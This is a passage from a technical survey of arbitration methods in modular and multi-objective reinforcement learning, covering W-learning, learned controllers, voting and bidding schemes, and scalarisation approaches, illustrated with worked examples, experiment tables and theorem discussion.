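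In the two-junction example, suppose East's light changes almost at random early in training. Cars from West pile up there, and West learns the W-value of 10. East then learns to clear the main road, and its true loss falls to 2. Scaled by C = 0.5, this loss should count as only 1, and West's own learner should win with 4. But the remote learner already leads with a scaled value of 5, and W-learning doesn't update the leader's W-value. Unless West sometimes picks its leader at random, it will keep holding back cars for a junction that now has room.

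The pseudocode for DWL updates every learner's W-value on each step, including the leader's. Followed literally, it would correct the leader's outdated W-value but bring back the endless alternation that Humphrys's exception for the leader prevents. The exception may simply be missing from the pseudocode, since the text defines a W-value by what happens when the agent doesn't follow the learner. Kušić and colleagues state the exception explicitly.

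They also reduce the influence of early W-samples by multiplying each new loss sample by (1 − α_Q)^1.5, where α_Q is the Q-learning rate, equal to 1/n on the nth visit to a state and action. The factor is 0 on the first visit, 0.35 on the second and 0.85 on the tenth, so losses have little influence until the Q-values are based on some experience.

Even so, the total travel time fluctuated more in the second half of training, possibly because the W-values were still adjusting to better Q-values and changing which learners led. In heavy traffic, the four agents needed about 11,000 simulated runs, or roughly 90 hours of computing, before they did better than no control.

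### Rewards on different scales

Units matter in a second way in DWL, because an agent compares its own losses with losses measured in its neighbours' units. If East calculated its rewards in seconds of waiting and West used minutes, East's loss of 10 would become 600. Even with C = 0.01, East's scaled value would be 6, which would overrule West's 4. Lowering C further would solve the problem between East and West, but it would also leave every neighbour that used minutes with almost no influence, since C multiplies all remote values equally.

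This problem can arise even when all the agents use the same formula. On the motorway, the congestion penalty was the total time vehicles spent in a section, which tends to be greater in a longer section. The bottleneck section was shorter than the others, so Kušić and colleagues multiplied the penalty by 1.25 for the agent next to the bottleneck and by 0.75 for the rest.

### Few successors

All these applications were simulations. Few if any papers from 2025 or 2026 seem to have developed DWL further, and the later neural-network work from Trinity College Dublin went back to single agents. Hribar and colleagues cite the motorway and electricity studies as earlier successes of W-learning, but their own Deep W-Networks have no remote learners. Rosero and colleagues use "Distributed W-Learning" in a section heading, although their system is one web server with no neighbours.

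Designers also still set the cooperation coefficient by hand. Dusparic and Cahill planned in 2009 to have agents learn how much to cooperate, and Kušić and colleagues still listed an adaptive coefficient as future work in 2021. A neural version of multi-agent W-learning would take a lot of computation if it copied Deep W-Networks, which use four networks for each objective. The junction with two objectives of its own and eight belonging to its neighbours would need 40 networks.

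## Choosing by learned controller, vote or bid

W-learning compares the learners' losses, which is valid only if their rewards share a scale, and it calculates each loss as if that learner will control the agent from the next step on. Instead of comparing losses, other methods train a controller to choose which learner to follow, let the learners vote, or have them make bids that reduce their own reward. Each of these methods avoids one or both problems.

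### A controller trained on the overall reward

Long-Ji Lin's hierarchical Q-learning (1993) places a controller above the learners. The controller is itself a Q-learner, but it chooses between learners instead of moves. It keeps a value Q(x,i) for following learner i in state x, and updates it with the overall reward r:

Q(x,i) ← (1 − α) Q(x,i) + α [ r + γ max_j Q(y,j) ]

Here j indexes the learners. When the controller picks learner i, the agent carries out that learner's preferred action. Humphrys tested this method in the house robot. He considered Q(x,i) clearly easier to learn than Q(x,a), because the learners already propose sensible actions.

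The controller never uses the learners' Q-values. If a programmer multiplies all of one learner's rewards by 10, that learner proposes the same actions, so the controller faces the same choice.

The controller can also correct for the learners' false assumption of future control. In the earlier example with A and B, suppose the overall reward is the sum of their rewards. In s2, following A gives 10 − 12 = −2 and following B gives 0, so the controller follows B. In s1, following A takes the agent left to s2, which is worth 0, while following B takes it right for a reward of 5, so the controller follows B again. The agent avoids the Pareto-dominated path, although A's table still contains a value of 10 for going left.

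Humphrys doubted that the agent needed a controller. The controller had learned rules such as following the dirt learner if dirt was visible, and otherwise following the plug learner if the plug was visible. He argued that the learners' own values could have produced the same ranking without any overall reward. This holds only if the learners' rewards are the right sizes, and he used the overall score to search for those sizes.

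A controller can also need a large table, because it has to observe everything that affects the overall reward and store one value for each learner in each state. For the house robot, with eight learners and nine moves, the table would be only a ninth smaller than the single Q-learner's.

Simpkins and Isbell revived the idea in 2019 so that programmers could combine separately written learners without adjusting their rewards. Their method, Arbi-Q, trains the controller with Sarsa. In the rabbit world, the controller receives a reward of 1 when the rabbit eats, 0 when the wolf catches it, and 0.5 on every other step.

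When the reward scales matched, Arbi-Q eventually scored about as well as an agent that sums Q-values. Multiplying the wolf learner's rewards by 10, which had hurt the summing agent, made no visible difference to Arbi-Q. Arbi-Q also learned equally well whether the rabbit's learners used Q-learning or Sarsa. This fits the example with A and B, where the controller made the right choice despite A's inflated value.

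The comparison between the two methods favours Arbi-Q, because its controller trained on the score used to judge both agents, while the summing agent never received that score. This advantage matters less for the finding about reward scales, which compares Arbi-Q with itself.

Arbi-Q is still subject to the impossibility result on arbitration. Simpkins and Isbell point out that, if the controller counts as a module, Arbi-Q gives up the condition that no single module's preference always decides the action. They suggest thinking of the controller's reward as the score in a video game, and admit that it may not be obvious how to write that reward.

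They also state that Negotiated W-learning had done worse than summing on problems like the rabbit's, and conclude that it must be worse than Arbi-Q too. This comparison is indirect, because their experiments did not include W-learning.

### Weights instead of a single winner

Like ordinary W-learning, Arbi-Q always carries out some learner's preferred action. Gupta and colleagues found this a serious handicap. In their version of the rabbit world, the predator follows the rabbit almost constantly. If the controller follows the food learner, the rabbit ignores the predator, and if it follows the predator learner, the rabbit ignores the food. The rabbit needs whichever safe move brings it closest to food.

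Their alternative, GRACIAS, has a controller that gives each learner a weight between 0 and 1 in every state. The agent then takes the action with the highest weighted total:

max_a Σ_i w_i(x) Q_i(x,a)

In the earlier table of Q-values, A values actions a, b and c at 11, 7 and 10, and B values them at 5, 10 and 9. A controller that must follow either A or B can choose only a or b. With weights of 0.5 each, the weighted totals are 8, 8.5 and 9.5, so the agent takes the compromise, c. With weights of 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B, the agent takes a, and with the weights reversed it takes b. A weight of 1 for one learner and 0 for the rest reproduces Arbi-Q, while equal weights reproduce the summed-values rule.

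The weights are continuous, so the controller can't keep a table entry for each possible choice. Gupta and colleagues instead train a neural network to output the weights, adjusting it towards outputs with higher estimated reward. The controller's task is unstable because the learners train at the same time, and the same weights can produce a different action after the Q-values change.

The convergence proof requires the controller's learning rate to shrink faster than the learners' rates, so that the ratio of its rate to theirs approaches zero. The controller then barely changes while the learners adapt to it, and it learns from Q-values that have nearly settled. The proof guarantees convergence only to a local optimum. It also assumes Q-tables, whereas the learners in the experiments used neural networks.

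GRACIAS learned good policies with all five reward scales tested in the rabbit world. With mismatched rewards, it also did better than Arbi-Q and the summing agent in a racing game and in Qbert. It eventually performed about as well as a single neural-network learner but needed less training. When the rewards were comparable, it was slightly slower at first than the summing agent because it had to learn the weights.

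In the same tests, Arbi-Q learned slowly and settled on worse policies. Gupta and colleagues also noticed that the learning curves in the 2019 paper use different horizontal scales. Arbi-Q had needed orders of magnitude more steps than the summing agent, a difference not discussed in the 2019 paper.

Tomasz Tajmajer's *Modular Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning with Decision Values* (2018) falls between a fixed sum and a separate controller. Each objective has its own deep Q-network and a decision value, which indicates how much the choice of action matters to that objective in the current state. The agent weights the Q-values by the decision values before combining them. The designer can also change the objectives' priorities after training. Like a W-value, a decision value is one number per learner per state, but it scales the learner's influence on every action, so the agent can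 still choose a compromise.

A controller can also combine policies that have no Q-values to compare. *Heterogeneous Knowledge for Augmented Modular Reinforcement Learning* (2023) includes policies that were trained on unknown reward functions and supply only a probability for each action. One version of its controller selects a single module, and the other takes a weighted average of several modules' preferences. Suppose one policy gives left a probability of 0.6 and straight ahead 0.4, while another gives right 0.6 and straight ahead 0.4. With equal weights, the average favours the compromise, giving straight ahead 0.4 and left and right 0.3 each.

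Averaging the probabilities also allows policies with different sets of actions, since a policy gives a probability of 0 to any action it lacks. But the average then treats an unfamiliar action like a rejected one. If the dirt learner has never evaluated the water spray, its 0 counts against spraying even when spraying would do it no harm.

### Votes with equal influence

A controller needs an overall reward, and sometimes there is no agreed way to write one. Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, consider an agent whose designer doesn't know which moral theory is right. One theory may count harm to people and another broken rules, with no obvious way to convert one into the other. Each theory has its own reward function and a credence, the probability that the theory is correct. Ecoffet and Lehman want a theory's influence to depend on its credence,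 not on the size of its rewards.

Their first method, Nash voting, gives each theory's learner the same budget of votes for an episode. At every step, each learner votes for or against each action, and larger votes use up more of its budget. The agent multiplies each learner's votes by the credence in its theory, adds up the results for each action, and takes the action with the highest total. If a learner's votes would exceed its remaining budget, the agent scales them down to fit, and the learner has no votes left for the rest of the episode.

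The learners train against one another, each trying to maximize its own reward. The aim is a Nash equilibrium, in which no learner could get more reward by changing only its own way of voting.

Ecoffet and Lehman tested this on versions of the trolley problem. A runaway trolley will hit X people unless the agent switches it to a track with one person on it. Switching is worth −1 to both learners. Doing nothing is worth −X to the utilitarian learner, which counts everyone harmed, and 0 to the deontological learner, which counts only the harm the agent causes.

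If the episode contains only this decision, the learners have no reason to save votes, so both spend their whole budgets and the theory with the higher credence wins whatever the value of X. When an episode contained two trolley problems that shared one budget, the learners sometimes saved votes if little was at stake in the first, which made the result partly sensitive to X.

Nash voting also misses compromises. In another version, the agent can push a large man in front of the trolley, switch it to a track with two people on it, or do nothing. The utilitarian learner prefers pushing and the deontological learner prefers doing nothing, but switching is nearly as good for each of them. Switching almost never won in the tests, because the learner with the higher credence puts its whole budget into its preferred action and wins.

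Training was often unstable too. Ecoffet and Lehman also warn, without having tested it, that a learner might steer the agent into situations where the other learners have a lot at stake, to make them use up their votes.

Variance voting removes the tactics by calculating the votes directly from the Q-values:

vote_i(x,a) = [ Q_i(x,a) − μ_i(x) ] / σ_i

Here μ_i(x) is the learner's average Q-value over the actions in state x. The divisor σ_i measures how much its Q-values usually vary between actions. It is the square root of their average variance over the states that the agent visits. Multiplying a learner's rewards by 10 multiplies the numerator and σ_i by 10, so the votes don't change. The agent then multiplies the votes by the credences and adds them.

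This method finds the compromise. The table applies the formula to the three-way choice with X = 10 and equal credences, treating it as the only decision:

| Action | Utilitarian value | Deontological value | Utilitarian vote | Deontological vote | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push the man | −1 | −4 | 0.83 | −1.37 | −0.27 |
| Switch | −2 | −1 | 0.58 | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| Do nothing | −10 | 0 | −1.41 | 0.98 | −0.21 |

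Ordinary W-learning would push the man here, because the utilitarian learner loses 9 if the agent does nothing and the deontological learner loses only 4 if it pushes. The pure rule would switch, since each learner then loses only 1. Both results depend on treating the two theories' units as equal, which variance voting avoids.

Averaging the variance over many states lets the votes reflect how much is at stake in each state. Suppose X is 2 in half of the original trolley problems and 10 in the rest. The utilitarian learner's two options differ by 1 when X = 2 and by 9 when X = 10, and its σ is 3.2. The deontological learner's options always differ by 1, and its σ is 0.5. The utilitarian votes therefore differ by 0.31 when X = 2 and by 2.8 when X = 10, while the deontological votes always differ by 2. With equal credences, the agent does nothing when X = 2 and switches when X = 10.

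The weakness of variance voting is that an option no learner would choose can change the result. Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" action worth −300 to the utilitarian learner and −10 to the deontological one. In the example with X = 2 or 10, that action would raise σ to about 140 for the utilitarian learner and 4.5 for the deontological one. At X = 10, the utilitarian gap between switching and doing nothing would fall from 2.8 to 0.06, and the deontological gap from 2 to 0.22. The agent would therefore do nothing instead of switching.

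In this small example, the designer could remove the doomsday action, but such actions are harder to recognise in general. Nash voting did not have this problem in the tests, and W-learning wouldn't either, because each learner's loss depends only on its own preferred action and the leader's. An action that no learner prefers doesn't affect these losses.

Variance voting uses Sarsa-style updates, so the Q-values reflect what the whole agent does. Once the σ values settle, the method is equivalent to training a single learner on a weighted sum of the rewards, with weights of C_i/σ_i, where C_i is the credence. It therefore sets the reward weights automatically. However, the σ values might never settle, because they depend on the agent's policy, which depends on them. Ecoffet and Lehman constructed an example in which the values never settle, although they did settle in their experiments.

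The credences let the designer strengthen or weaken a learner. W-learning has no comparable setting, and the normalisation that Humphrys rejected did not let the designer do this either. Ecoffet and Lehman also show how to train the networks on many credences, so that a designer can change them later without retraining.

### Bids for control

In the system that Shabadi and Mallik published in 2026, each learner chooses a bid as well as an action. The agent holds an auction every τ steps and follows the highest bidder until the next auction, breaking ties at random. A penalized bid b reduces the learner's reward by ρb, where the penalty coefficient ρ is between 0 and 1. Under Winner-Pays, only the winner is penalized, and bids are whole numbers from 0 to a maximum β. Under All-Pay, every learner is penalized, and bids can be any number in that range.

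Without the penalty, a learner could always bid the maximum and lose nothing by it. In the Cat Feeder experiment described below, learners without a penalty did overbid, and the agent scored lower as a result. A very large penalty was also harmful, because it discouraged the learners from bidding at all.

How much a learner should bid depends on its control gain:

G_i(x) = V_i^win(x) − V_i^lose(x)

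The first term is the reward that learner i can expect if it controls the next τ steps, plus the value of what follows. The second is the same sum if the rival whose actions are worst for learner i controls those steps instead. Neither term includes the penalty for the current bid.

This resembles the loss in W-learning, but it assumes that all the learners will keep bidding against one another in a Nash equilibrium, rather than that learner i will choose every later action.

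In the example with A and B, suppose that τ = 1 and Winner-Pays applies. In s2, A gains 10 from control and B gains 12, so B wins there and A gets 0. A therefore expects 0 in s1 whether the agent goes left or right. Its gain from control in s1 is 0, whereas W-learning calculated a loss of 10. A has no reason to pay for control, so the agent goes right.

Shabadi and Mallik prove a theorem about a single auction under each payment rule. Under Winner-Pays, the learner with the largest control gain wins in any pure Nash equilibrium, meaning one in which the learners don't choose their bids at random, if two conditions hold. The maximum penalty, ρβ, must be greater than every learner's control gain, and the largest gain must exceed all the others by more than ρ.

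The proof starts from the assumption that a rival outbids the learner with the largest gain. The rival must have something to gain, so its penalty is no more than its control gain and its bid is below the maximum. The learner with the largest gain could then bid one unit more than the rival and still come out ahead, so the original bids were not an equilibrium.

This argument doesn't cover ties. Suppose ρ = 0.5, the two gains are 2.75 and 2, and both learners bid 4. Each pays 2 if it wins. The first learner expects 0.5 × (2.75 − 2) = 0.375 from the tie, but only 2.75 − 2.5 = 0.25 if it bids 5. The second expects 0 and can't do better. The tie is therefore a pure equilibrium, and the more urgent learner wins only half the time although both conditions hold. Requiring a lead of more than 2ρ instead of ρ would rule out such equilibria.

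The theorem for All-Pay requires at least three learners, with one gain strictly the largest and another strictly the second largest. There is then no pure equilibrium, but there is a unique equilibrium with random bids. In this equilibrium, the learner with the largest gain wins with probability

1 − G_second / (2 G_largest)

With gains of 8 and 4, the first learner's chance of winning is 1 − 4/16, or 75 per cent. The second learner bids 0 half the time, and then the first wins. Otherwise both choose their bids evenly from the same range, so each is equally likely to win. All the other learners bid 0. With closer gains of 8 and 7, the first learner's chance falls to about 56 per cent.

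Neither theorem shows that the agent maximises its total reward. In a simplified case with fixed goals and deadlines, Shabadi and Mallik prove that the auction favours a goal that is about to expire when all the others can wait. Their proof requires the penalty for missing a deadline to exceed every reward, but in Cat Feeder the two are equal.

### The Cat Feeder and Atari tests

In Cat Feeder, a robot on a 30 × 30 grid serves eight moving cats, each of which disappears after 200 steps. Feeding a cat earns 50, and letting one disappear costs 50. The score is the number of requests that the robot meets minus the number that expire. The other tests used the Atari games Assault and Air-Raid, with a separate learner for each enemy ship. The averages below come from ten training runs, with standard deviations in brackets:

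| System | Cat Feeder | Assault | Air-Raid |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-Pay | 72.5 (4.2) | 576.6 (43.2) | 3,870 (77) |
| Winner-Pays | 49.4 (4.2) | 556.1 (29.2) | 3,903 (90) |
| Deep W-Networks | −10.3 (2.4) | 310.8 (159.5) | 2,438 (626) |
| Single policy | −51.6 to −14.2 | 358.6 (26.0) | 3,549 (1,170) |

The range for the single policy in Cat Feeder covers three versions. The lowest-scoring version had no extra guidance, while the other two received small rewards for approaching the nearest cat or the one with the least time left. The scores of the version that scored −14.2 varied greatly between runs, with a standard deviation of 41.9.

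The bidding systems clearly did best in Cat Feeder and Assault. In Air-Raid, their lead over the single policy is less certain because that policy's results had a large standard deviation. The bidding agent also handled more objectives than it had trained with. When the researchers added copies of the same policy, the agent still performed well with up to 14 cats.

In Assault, the agent seems to have benefited mainly from having a separate learner for each ship, rather than from the bids. Most bids were 0, so a random tie-break usually decided which learner to follow, but the agent still scored far more than the single policy. Shabadi and Mallik suggest that separate learners make it easier to connect an action with its reward. The single policy also saw only one frame at a time, which makes that connection harder.

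In Cat Feeder, by contrast, the agent performed poorly when the learners could not submit bids of different sizes. All-Pay's lead over Winner-Pays depended on a network component that summarises all the active requests. Without it, All-Pay averaged 37.7 with a standard deviation of 50.3, while Winner-Pays averaged 51.7.

The Winner-Pays theorem doesn't explain the Cat Feeder results, because the maximum bid was 6 and the penalty coefficient was 0.1. A learner could pay at most 0.6, while saving a cat from expiring is worth up to 100. With control gains of 8 and 4, both learners would do best to bid 6 under Winner-Pays, and the choice would be left to chance. The learned bids still ranged from 0 to 6 and the agent did well, so the bids must have carried some useful information about urgency even though the theorem's conditions weren't met.

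### Why Deep W-Networks did badly

Shabadi and Mallik blame the weak signal that Deep W-Networks (DWN) receive when objectives are similar and the horizon is long. The size of the losses makes this plausible. With their discount factor of 0.99, a one-step delay loses about 0.46 of discounted reward for a cat ten steps away and 0.41 for a cat twenty steps away. The networks would have to detect a difference of about 0.05 between losses when the Q-values are above 40. The loss becomes large only when a delay might cause the robot to miss a cat.

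The update rule could be another cause. Shabadi and Mallik describe the W-network as predicting the negative of the temporal-difference error, the gap between a Q-value and the outcome used to update it. If their code follows the disputed formula in the DWN preprint, the signal would be weak in any environment, no matter how much the objectives differed.

DWN and the bidding system also differ in more than their arbitration rules. DWN learns Q-values, while the bidding system uses proximal policy optimisation, which adjusts a policy directly in small steps. Shabadi and Mallik ran the baselines themselves, using code from the earlier DWN work. In Cat Feeder, they trained DWN for longer than the bidding system, at 500 million steps against about 420 million. But they tuned the single policy over 40 trials and report no similar search for DWN.

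A fairer test of the bids would keep the same learners and training method but choose the leader by estimated loss. Without that test, the results show that the complete bidding system beat this version of DWN, but not how much of the difference came from bidding.

### What bidding leaves unsolved

Bids do not remove the problem of reward scales. The penalty for a learner's bid is in units of its own reward, so multiplying its rewards by 10 also multiplies its gain from control by 10 and makes the same penalty relatively smaller. The experiments avoided this problem because all the objectives in each environment were of the same kind. Shabadi and Mallik leave combining different kinds of objective for future work.

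They acknowledge that the auction can also sacrifice a larger total gain for one urgent objective, a weakness it shares with W-learning. Suppose one cat in a far corner has a control gain of 8, while five cats in the opposite corner have gains of 4 each. The isolated cat's learner can outbid any of the others, even though their gains add up to 20.

Shabadi and Mallik propose taking the urgency of groups into account, perhaps through majority voting. Otherwise, the five learners might struggle to cooperate even if they could pool their bids, because each would benefit if the robot came to their corner but would do better if another learner paid for it. The theorems don't cover this problem because they assume that a losing learner gets the same value whichever rival wins.

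## Comparison with scalarisation

A designer who can put all the rewards on one scale can multiply each reward by a weight and add the results, which is simpler than using a controller, a vote or an auction. The agent can apply the weights to the rewards before it learns or to the Q-values afterwards, and the choice affects its behaviour.

### Weighting before or after learning

If the weights come first, a single learner receives the weighted total of the rewards at each step and updates its Q-values towards

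Σ_i w_i r_i + γ max_b Q(y,b)

If they come afterwards, each learner trains on its own reward, and the agent takes the action with the highest weighted total of Q-values. With Q-learning, that total moves towards

Σ_i w_i r_i + γ Σ_i w_i max_b Q_i(y,b)

*Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey et al., 2022) describes this as a choice between resolving conflict at the level of rewards and doing so later, at the level of action values.

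The two formulas differ only in the next state, where each separate learner assumes its own best action will be taken. In the earlier example with A and B, this false assumption led to a dominated result, while a single learner trained on the sum of the rewards would have gone right and collected 5. Sarsa-style updates remove the difference if every learner observes the full state.

Separate values are easier to reuse when the weights change. A single learner stores only the weighted totals, so it has to learn again, while a designer can reweight separate Q-values directly, as in Humphrys's search for reward sizes. Sarsa-style values are for the policy the agent followed under the old weights. If they are accurate, reweighting them gives a policy at least as good as the old one under the new weights, but the agent usually has to keep learning to find the best policy.

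### Two learners and two actions

W-learning and a weighted sum of the same Q-values make identical choices when there are two learners and two actions. If both learners prefer the same action, either method takes it. Otherwise, suppose learner 1 prefers a and learner 2 prefers b. With the reward weights included, their losses from being overruled are

L_1 = w_1 [ Q_1(x,a) − Q_1(x,b) ]

L_2 = w_2 [ Q_2(x,b) − Q_2(x,a) ]

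W-learning takes action a if L_1 > L_2. Collecting the terms for a on the left and those for b on the right turns this condition into

w_1 Q_1(x,a) + w_2 Q_2(x,a) > w_1 Q_1(x,b) + w_2 Q_2(x,b)

which is exactly the condition for the weighted sum to choose a. The proof assumes exact losses, so W-values learned from unlucky samples can still lead to a different choice.

An experiment with only two objectives and two actions therefore can't show any benefit from comparing losses. If the learners also use Sarsa-style updates on full states, the W-learning agent solves the same problem as a single learner trained on the weighted rewards.

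### A third action or a third objective

When there is a third action, ordinary W-learning can miss a good compromise because no learner proposes it. Summing the objectives can pick that compromise, and so can the pure rule, which minimises the worst loss over all the actions.

The sum and the pure rule can choose different actions, though. Suppose one learner values actions a, b and c at 10, 0 and 4, and the other values them at 0, 10 and 4. Maximising the sum rules out c, because c totals 8 and a and b each total 10. The pure rule picks c, because the largest loss to either learner is 6 under c and 10 under a or b.

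With three objectives, as in the wet-floor example, W-learning and the sum can lead to different actions even when there are only two to choose from. In state X below, learner 1 loses 5 if the agent takes b, while learners 2 and 3 lose 3 each if it takes a. An agent using the sum takes b, because the total loss is 5 for b and 6 for a. Under W-learning the agent takes a, because learner 1 has the largest individual loss at stake.

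| State | Learner 1's loss under b | Learner 2's loss under a | Learner 3's loss under a | W-learning | Equal-weight sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 5 | 3 | 3 | a | b |
| Y | 5 | 5.5 | 0 | b | b |
| Z | 5 | 0 | 5.5 | b | b |

Maximising the weighted sum would select a in X under different weights, but no set of weights reproduces W-learning's choices in all three states. Selecting b in Y and Z requires 5.5w_2 > 5w_1 and 5.5w_3 > 5w_1, so w_2 and w_3 must each be more than 0.9 times w_1. But then 3w_2 + 3w_3 is more than 5.4w_1, so b is selected in X as well. With three or more learners, W-learning is therefore not equivalent to maximising a weighted sum, whatever the weights.

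### What weighted sums guarantee, and what they miss

If all the weights are positive, a policy that maximises the weighted sum of total returns is never Pareto-dominated. Any policy that dominated it would have returns at least as high on every objective and higher on at least one, so its weighted sum would exceed the maximum, which is impossible.

The weights have to be positive. If the second objective has a weight of 0, returns of (8,2) and (8,4) have the same score, and the agent may choose the worse one. The guarantee also applies only to the true optimum, which a learner with inaccurate value estimates may not find.

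However, weighted sums can't reach every undominated policy. Suppose three policies have returns of (10,0), (4,4) and (0,10). With weights of w and 1 − w, their scores are 10w, 4 and 10(1 − w). Either w or 1 − w is at least 0.5, so one of the extreme policies always scores at least 5, and no weights select (4,4). This policy lies in a concave part of the Pareto front, below the straight line between the extremes.

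Whether this matters depends on whether the user wants a good average over repeated runs or balance within each run. An agent that tosses a coin before each run to choose between the two extreme policies averages (5,5), which is better than (4,4) on both objectives, but none of its individual runs is balanced.

Ding, Vamplew and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments*, distinguish these two standards. A commuter choosing a route cares about the average over many trips, so the agent should average the returns before applying the user's formula. A patient cares about one course of treatment, so the agent should apply the formula to each outcome and then average the scores. If the formula takes the smaller of the two returns, the coin toss scores 5 by the commuter's standard and 0 by the patient's, while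 the policy with (4,4) scores 4 by both.

### Chebyshev scalarisation

A formula that isn't a sum can select the compromise directly. Chebyshev scalarisation starts from a reference point z, usually the best return available on each objective separately, and chooses the policy whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest:

min_π max_i w_i [ z_i − J_i(π) ]

Here J_i(π) is the total return of policy π on objective i. In the example, z is (10,10). With equal weights of 1, the largest shortfall is 10 for each extreme policy and 6 for the compromise, so the formula selects (4,4). Unequal weights favour one objective or the other.

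Humphrys's pure rule has the same form, with each learner's highest Q-value in the current state as the reference point and all the weights set to 1. Minimising the worst loss is therefore also a kind of scalarisation, but the agent applies it to the Q-values in each state rather than to the total returns of a whole policy.

The choice of scalarisation formula matters because Q-learning builds the value of a path from the values of its parts. A weighted sum allows this, since the score of a path is the score of its next reward plus the discounted score of the rest. With a minimum or a Chebyshev formula, the scores of the parts don't add up to the score of the path.

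Suppose an agent wants the smaller of its two reward totals to be as large as possible. It reaches a junction where going north gives rewards of (5,1) and going south gives (1,5), and both end the task. If it has already collected (6,0), north leads to totals of (11,1) and south to (7,5), so it should go south. If it has collected (0,6), north leads to (5,7) and south to (1,11), so it should go north. A Q-table with one entry per action at the junction can't represent both choices.

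The agent can include its accumulated rewards in the state, but this multiplies the size of the table. With 20 possible totals for each of two objectives, each original state becomes 400 states. When outcomes are uncertain and the user cares about averages, even this larger state may not be enough.

### The Space Traders experiments

Ding and colleagues tested the problem in Space Traders, a task with only two decisions. A ship carries goods from planet A to planet B and then returns with the payment. On each leg the agent chooses one of three routes:

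| Route | Success from A to B | Average time | Success from B to A | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect | 100% | 12 | 100% | 10 |
| Direct | 90% | 5.5 | 90% | 7.9 |
| Teleport | 85% | 0 | 85% | 0 |

The agent should complete at least 88 per cent of missions and, subject to that, take as little time as possible. The best of the nine fixed plans is to fly direct to B and return by the indirect route. It succeeds on 90 per cent of missions and takes 14.5 units of time on average, including failed missions.

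The baseline was a form of Q-learning with separate values for success and time, and its state included the rewards expected so far. After 20,000 missions, it had found the desired plan in 1 of 20 runs. In 13 runs it chose the reverse order, indirect then direct, which succeeds equally often but takes 19.9 units.

The mistake begins at planet B. A ship gets its success reward only when it returns home, so the agent's information at B doesn't reflect the missions that failed on the way there. The agent chooses the direct route home because it is faster than the indirect route and its 90 per cent success rate seems to meet the requirement. This choice means it has to take the indirect route on the outward leg, because two direct legs succeed only 81 per cent of the time.

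Ding and colleagues then tried three remedies. They gave a penalty for every failed mission, they added statistics about missions that never reached the current state, and they had the agent commit to one of the nine complete plans before departure. They call these complete plans policy options. The table shows how many of 20 runs ended with the desired plan, with a constant learning rate and with one that shrank to zero:

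| Method | Constant rate | Shrinking rate | Result in a modified task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 | 0 | none reported |
| Penalty for failure | 10 | 20 | 0 with an extra stop on the direct route |
| Statistics from other missions | 15 | 20 | 0 with the times of the two legs changed |
| Policy options | 14 | 20 | none reported |

Policy options avoid the mistake at B, so their six failures came from noise. The desired plan's 90 per cent is only slightly above the 88 per cent threshold, so a few unlucky missions can push its estimate below it. A lucky streak can also push the estimate for a plan that should fail above the threshold. The shrinking learning rate removed this noise, but it also made the baseline choose the same wrong plan in all 20 runs.

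Committing to complete plans works only in tiny tasks. With three actions, there are nine possible plans for two states but 59,049 for ten. W-learning does not solve this problem, since it also chooses from values in the current state and cannot enforce an average over all missions.

A weighted sum also cannot select the desired plan. Suppose a completed mission is worth M units of time. The desired plan scores higher than two indirect legs only if M is below 75, and higher than teleporting out and returning indirect only if M is above 120. But the user could do better by having the agent fly indirect both ways on 20 per cent of missions and teleport out and return indirect on the rest, which succeeds 88 per cent of the time and takes only 11.2 units on average. So the desired plan is best only if the agent must follow the same plan on every mission, as Ding and colleagues assume.

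### Protecting the lowest total return

W-learning protects the learner with the most to lose at the current step. A max-min method instead protects the objective with the lowest total return over the whole task:

max_π min_i J_i(π)

These can lead to very different behaviour. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Byeon et al., 2024) discusses an agent that stays in one state and repeatedly chooses between rewards of (3,0), (0,3) and (1,1). With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 on every step adds up to 10, so always choosing (1,1) returns (10,10). The max-min policy chooses at random between the other two actions, which returns (15,15) on average.

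The pure rule takes the compromise on every step, because the worst loss there is 2 instead of 3. Ordinary W-learning has a tie in this example, but the tie disappears if the first action gives 3.1 instead of 3. Learner 1 then has the larger loss and leads on every step, so the returns are (31,0). Learner 2 loses 3 on every step and receives nothing, but its W-value stays at 3 because each loss sample is calculated as if learner 2 will control the agent from the next step on.

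Park and colleagues find the max-min value by searching over weights. For each set of weights, they calculate the highest weighted return that any policy can achieve, then look for the weights that minimise this return. In the original example, this return is 30 if all the weight is on one objective and 15 if the weights are equal. The minimum of 15 is also the best guaranteed return for the worse-off objective.

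Finding the weights doesn't by itself give the right policy. With equal weights, the first two actions tie, and an agent that always takes one of them leaves the other objective with nothing. Park and colleagues therefore add a small bonus for randomness. If α is the size of the bonus, the agent takes each of these actions with probability

1 / (2 + e^(−1/(2α)))

With α = 0.1, that is 49.8 per cent each, and the compromise accounts for the remaining 0.3 per cent.

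Max-min methods still need rewards on comparable scales. An objective whose returns are always small can determine the policy by itself, much as one learner with very low Q-values could under the Rawlsian rule that Humphrys rejected. Weighting the returns can correct for this, but someone has to choose the weights.

The same principle can guide training instead of the final choice. *Theoretical Study of Conflict-Avoidant Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) trains one policy for several tasks and adjusts the policy's parameters to make the smallest improvement on any task as large as possible.

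Suppose a policy has two parameters. The gradient, which gives the direction of fastest improvement, is (3,−1) for task 1 and (−1,1) for task 2. Adding the gradients gives (2,0). A small step in that direction improves task 1 at a rate of 6 but worsens task 2 at a rate of 2. Weighting the gradients by 0.3 and 0.7 gives (0.2,0.4), which improves both tasks at a rate of 0.2.

This balance slows training. In the theoretical analysis by Wang and colleagues, halving the permitted error requires about 32 times as many samples, compared with 8 times for a faster variant that follows the balanced direction less closely. Training also stops once no direction improves every task, which can happen at many different trade-offs, and the user can't choose which one.

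### When priorities change

A single network can adapt to new priorities without retraining if it receives the objectives' weights as an input. This weakens a common argument for separate learners, that they adapt better because the designer can reweight their Q-values without retraining them. In *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Abels, Roijers and colleagues (2019) built such a network for tasks in which the importance of each objective changes over time. The network takes the state and the current weights, and outputs a separate Q-value for each objective and action. The agent multiplies these Q-values by the weights and takes the action with the highest total.

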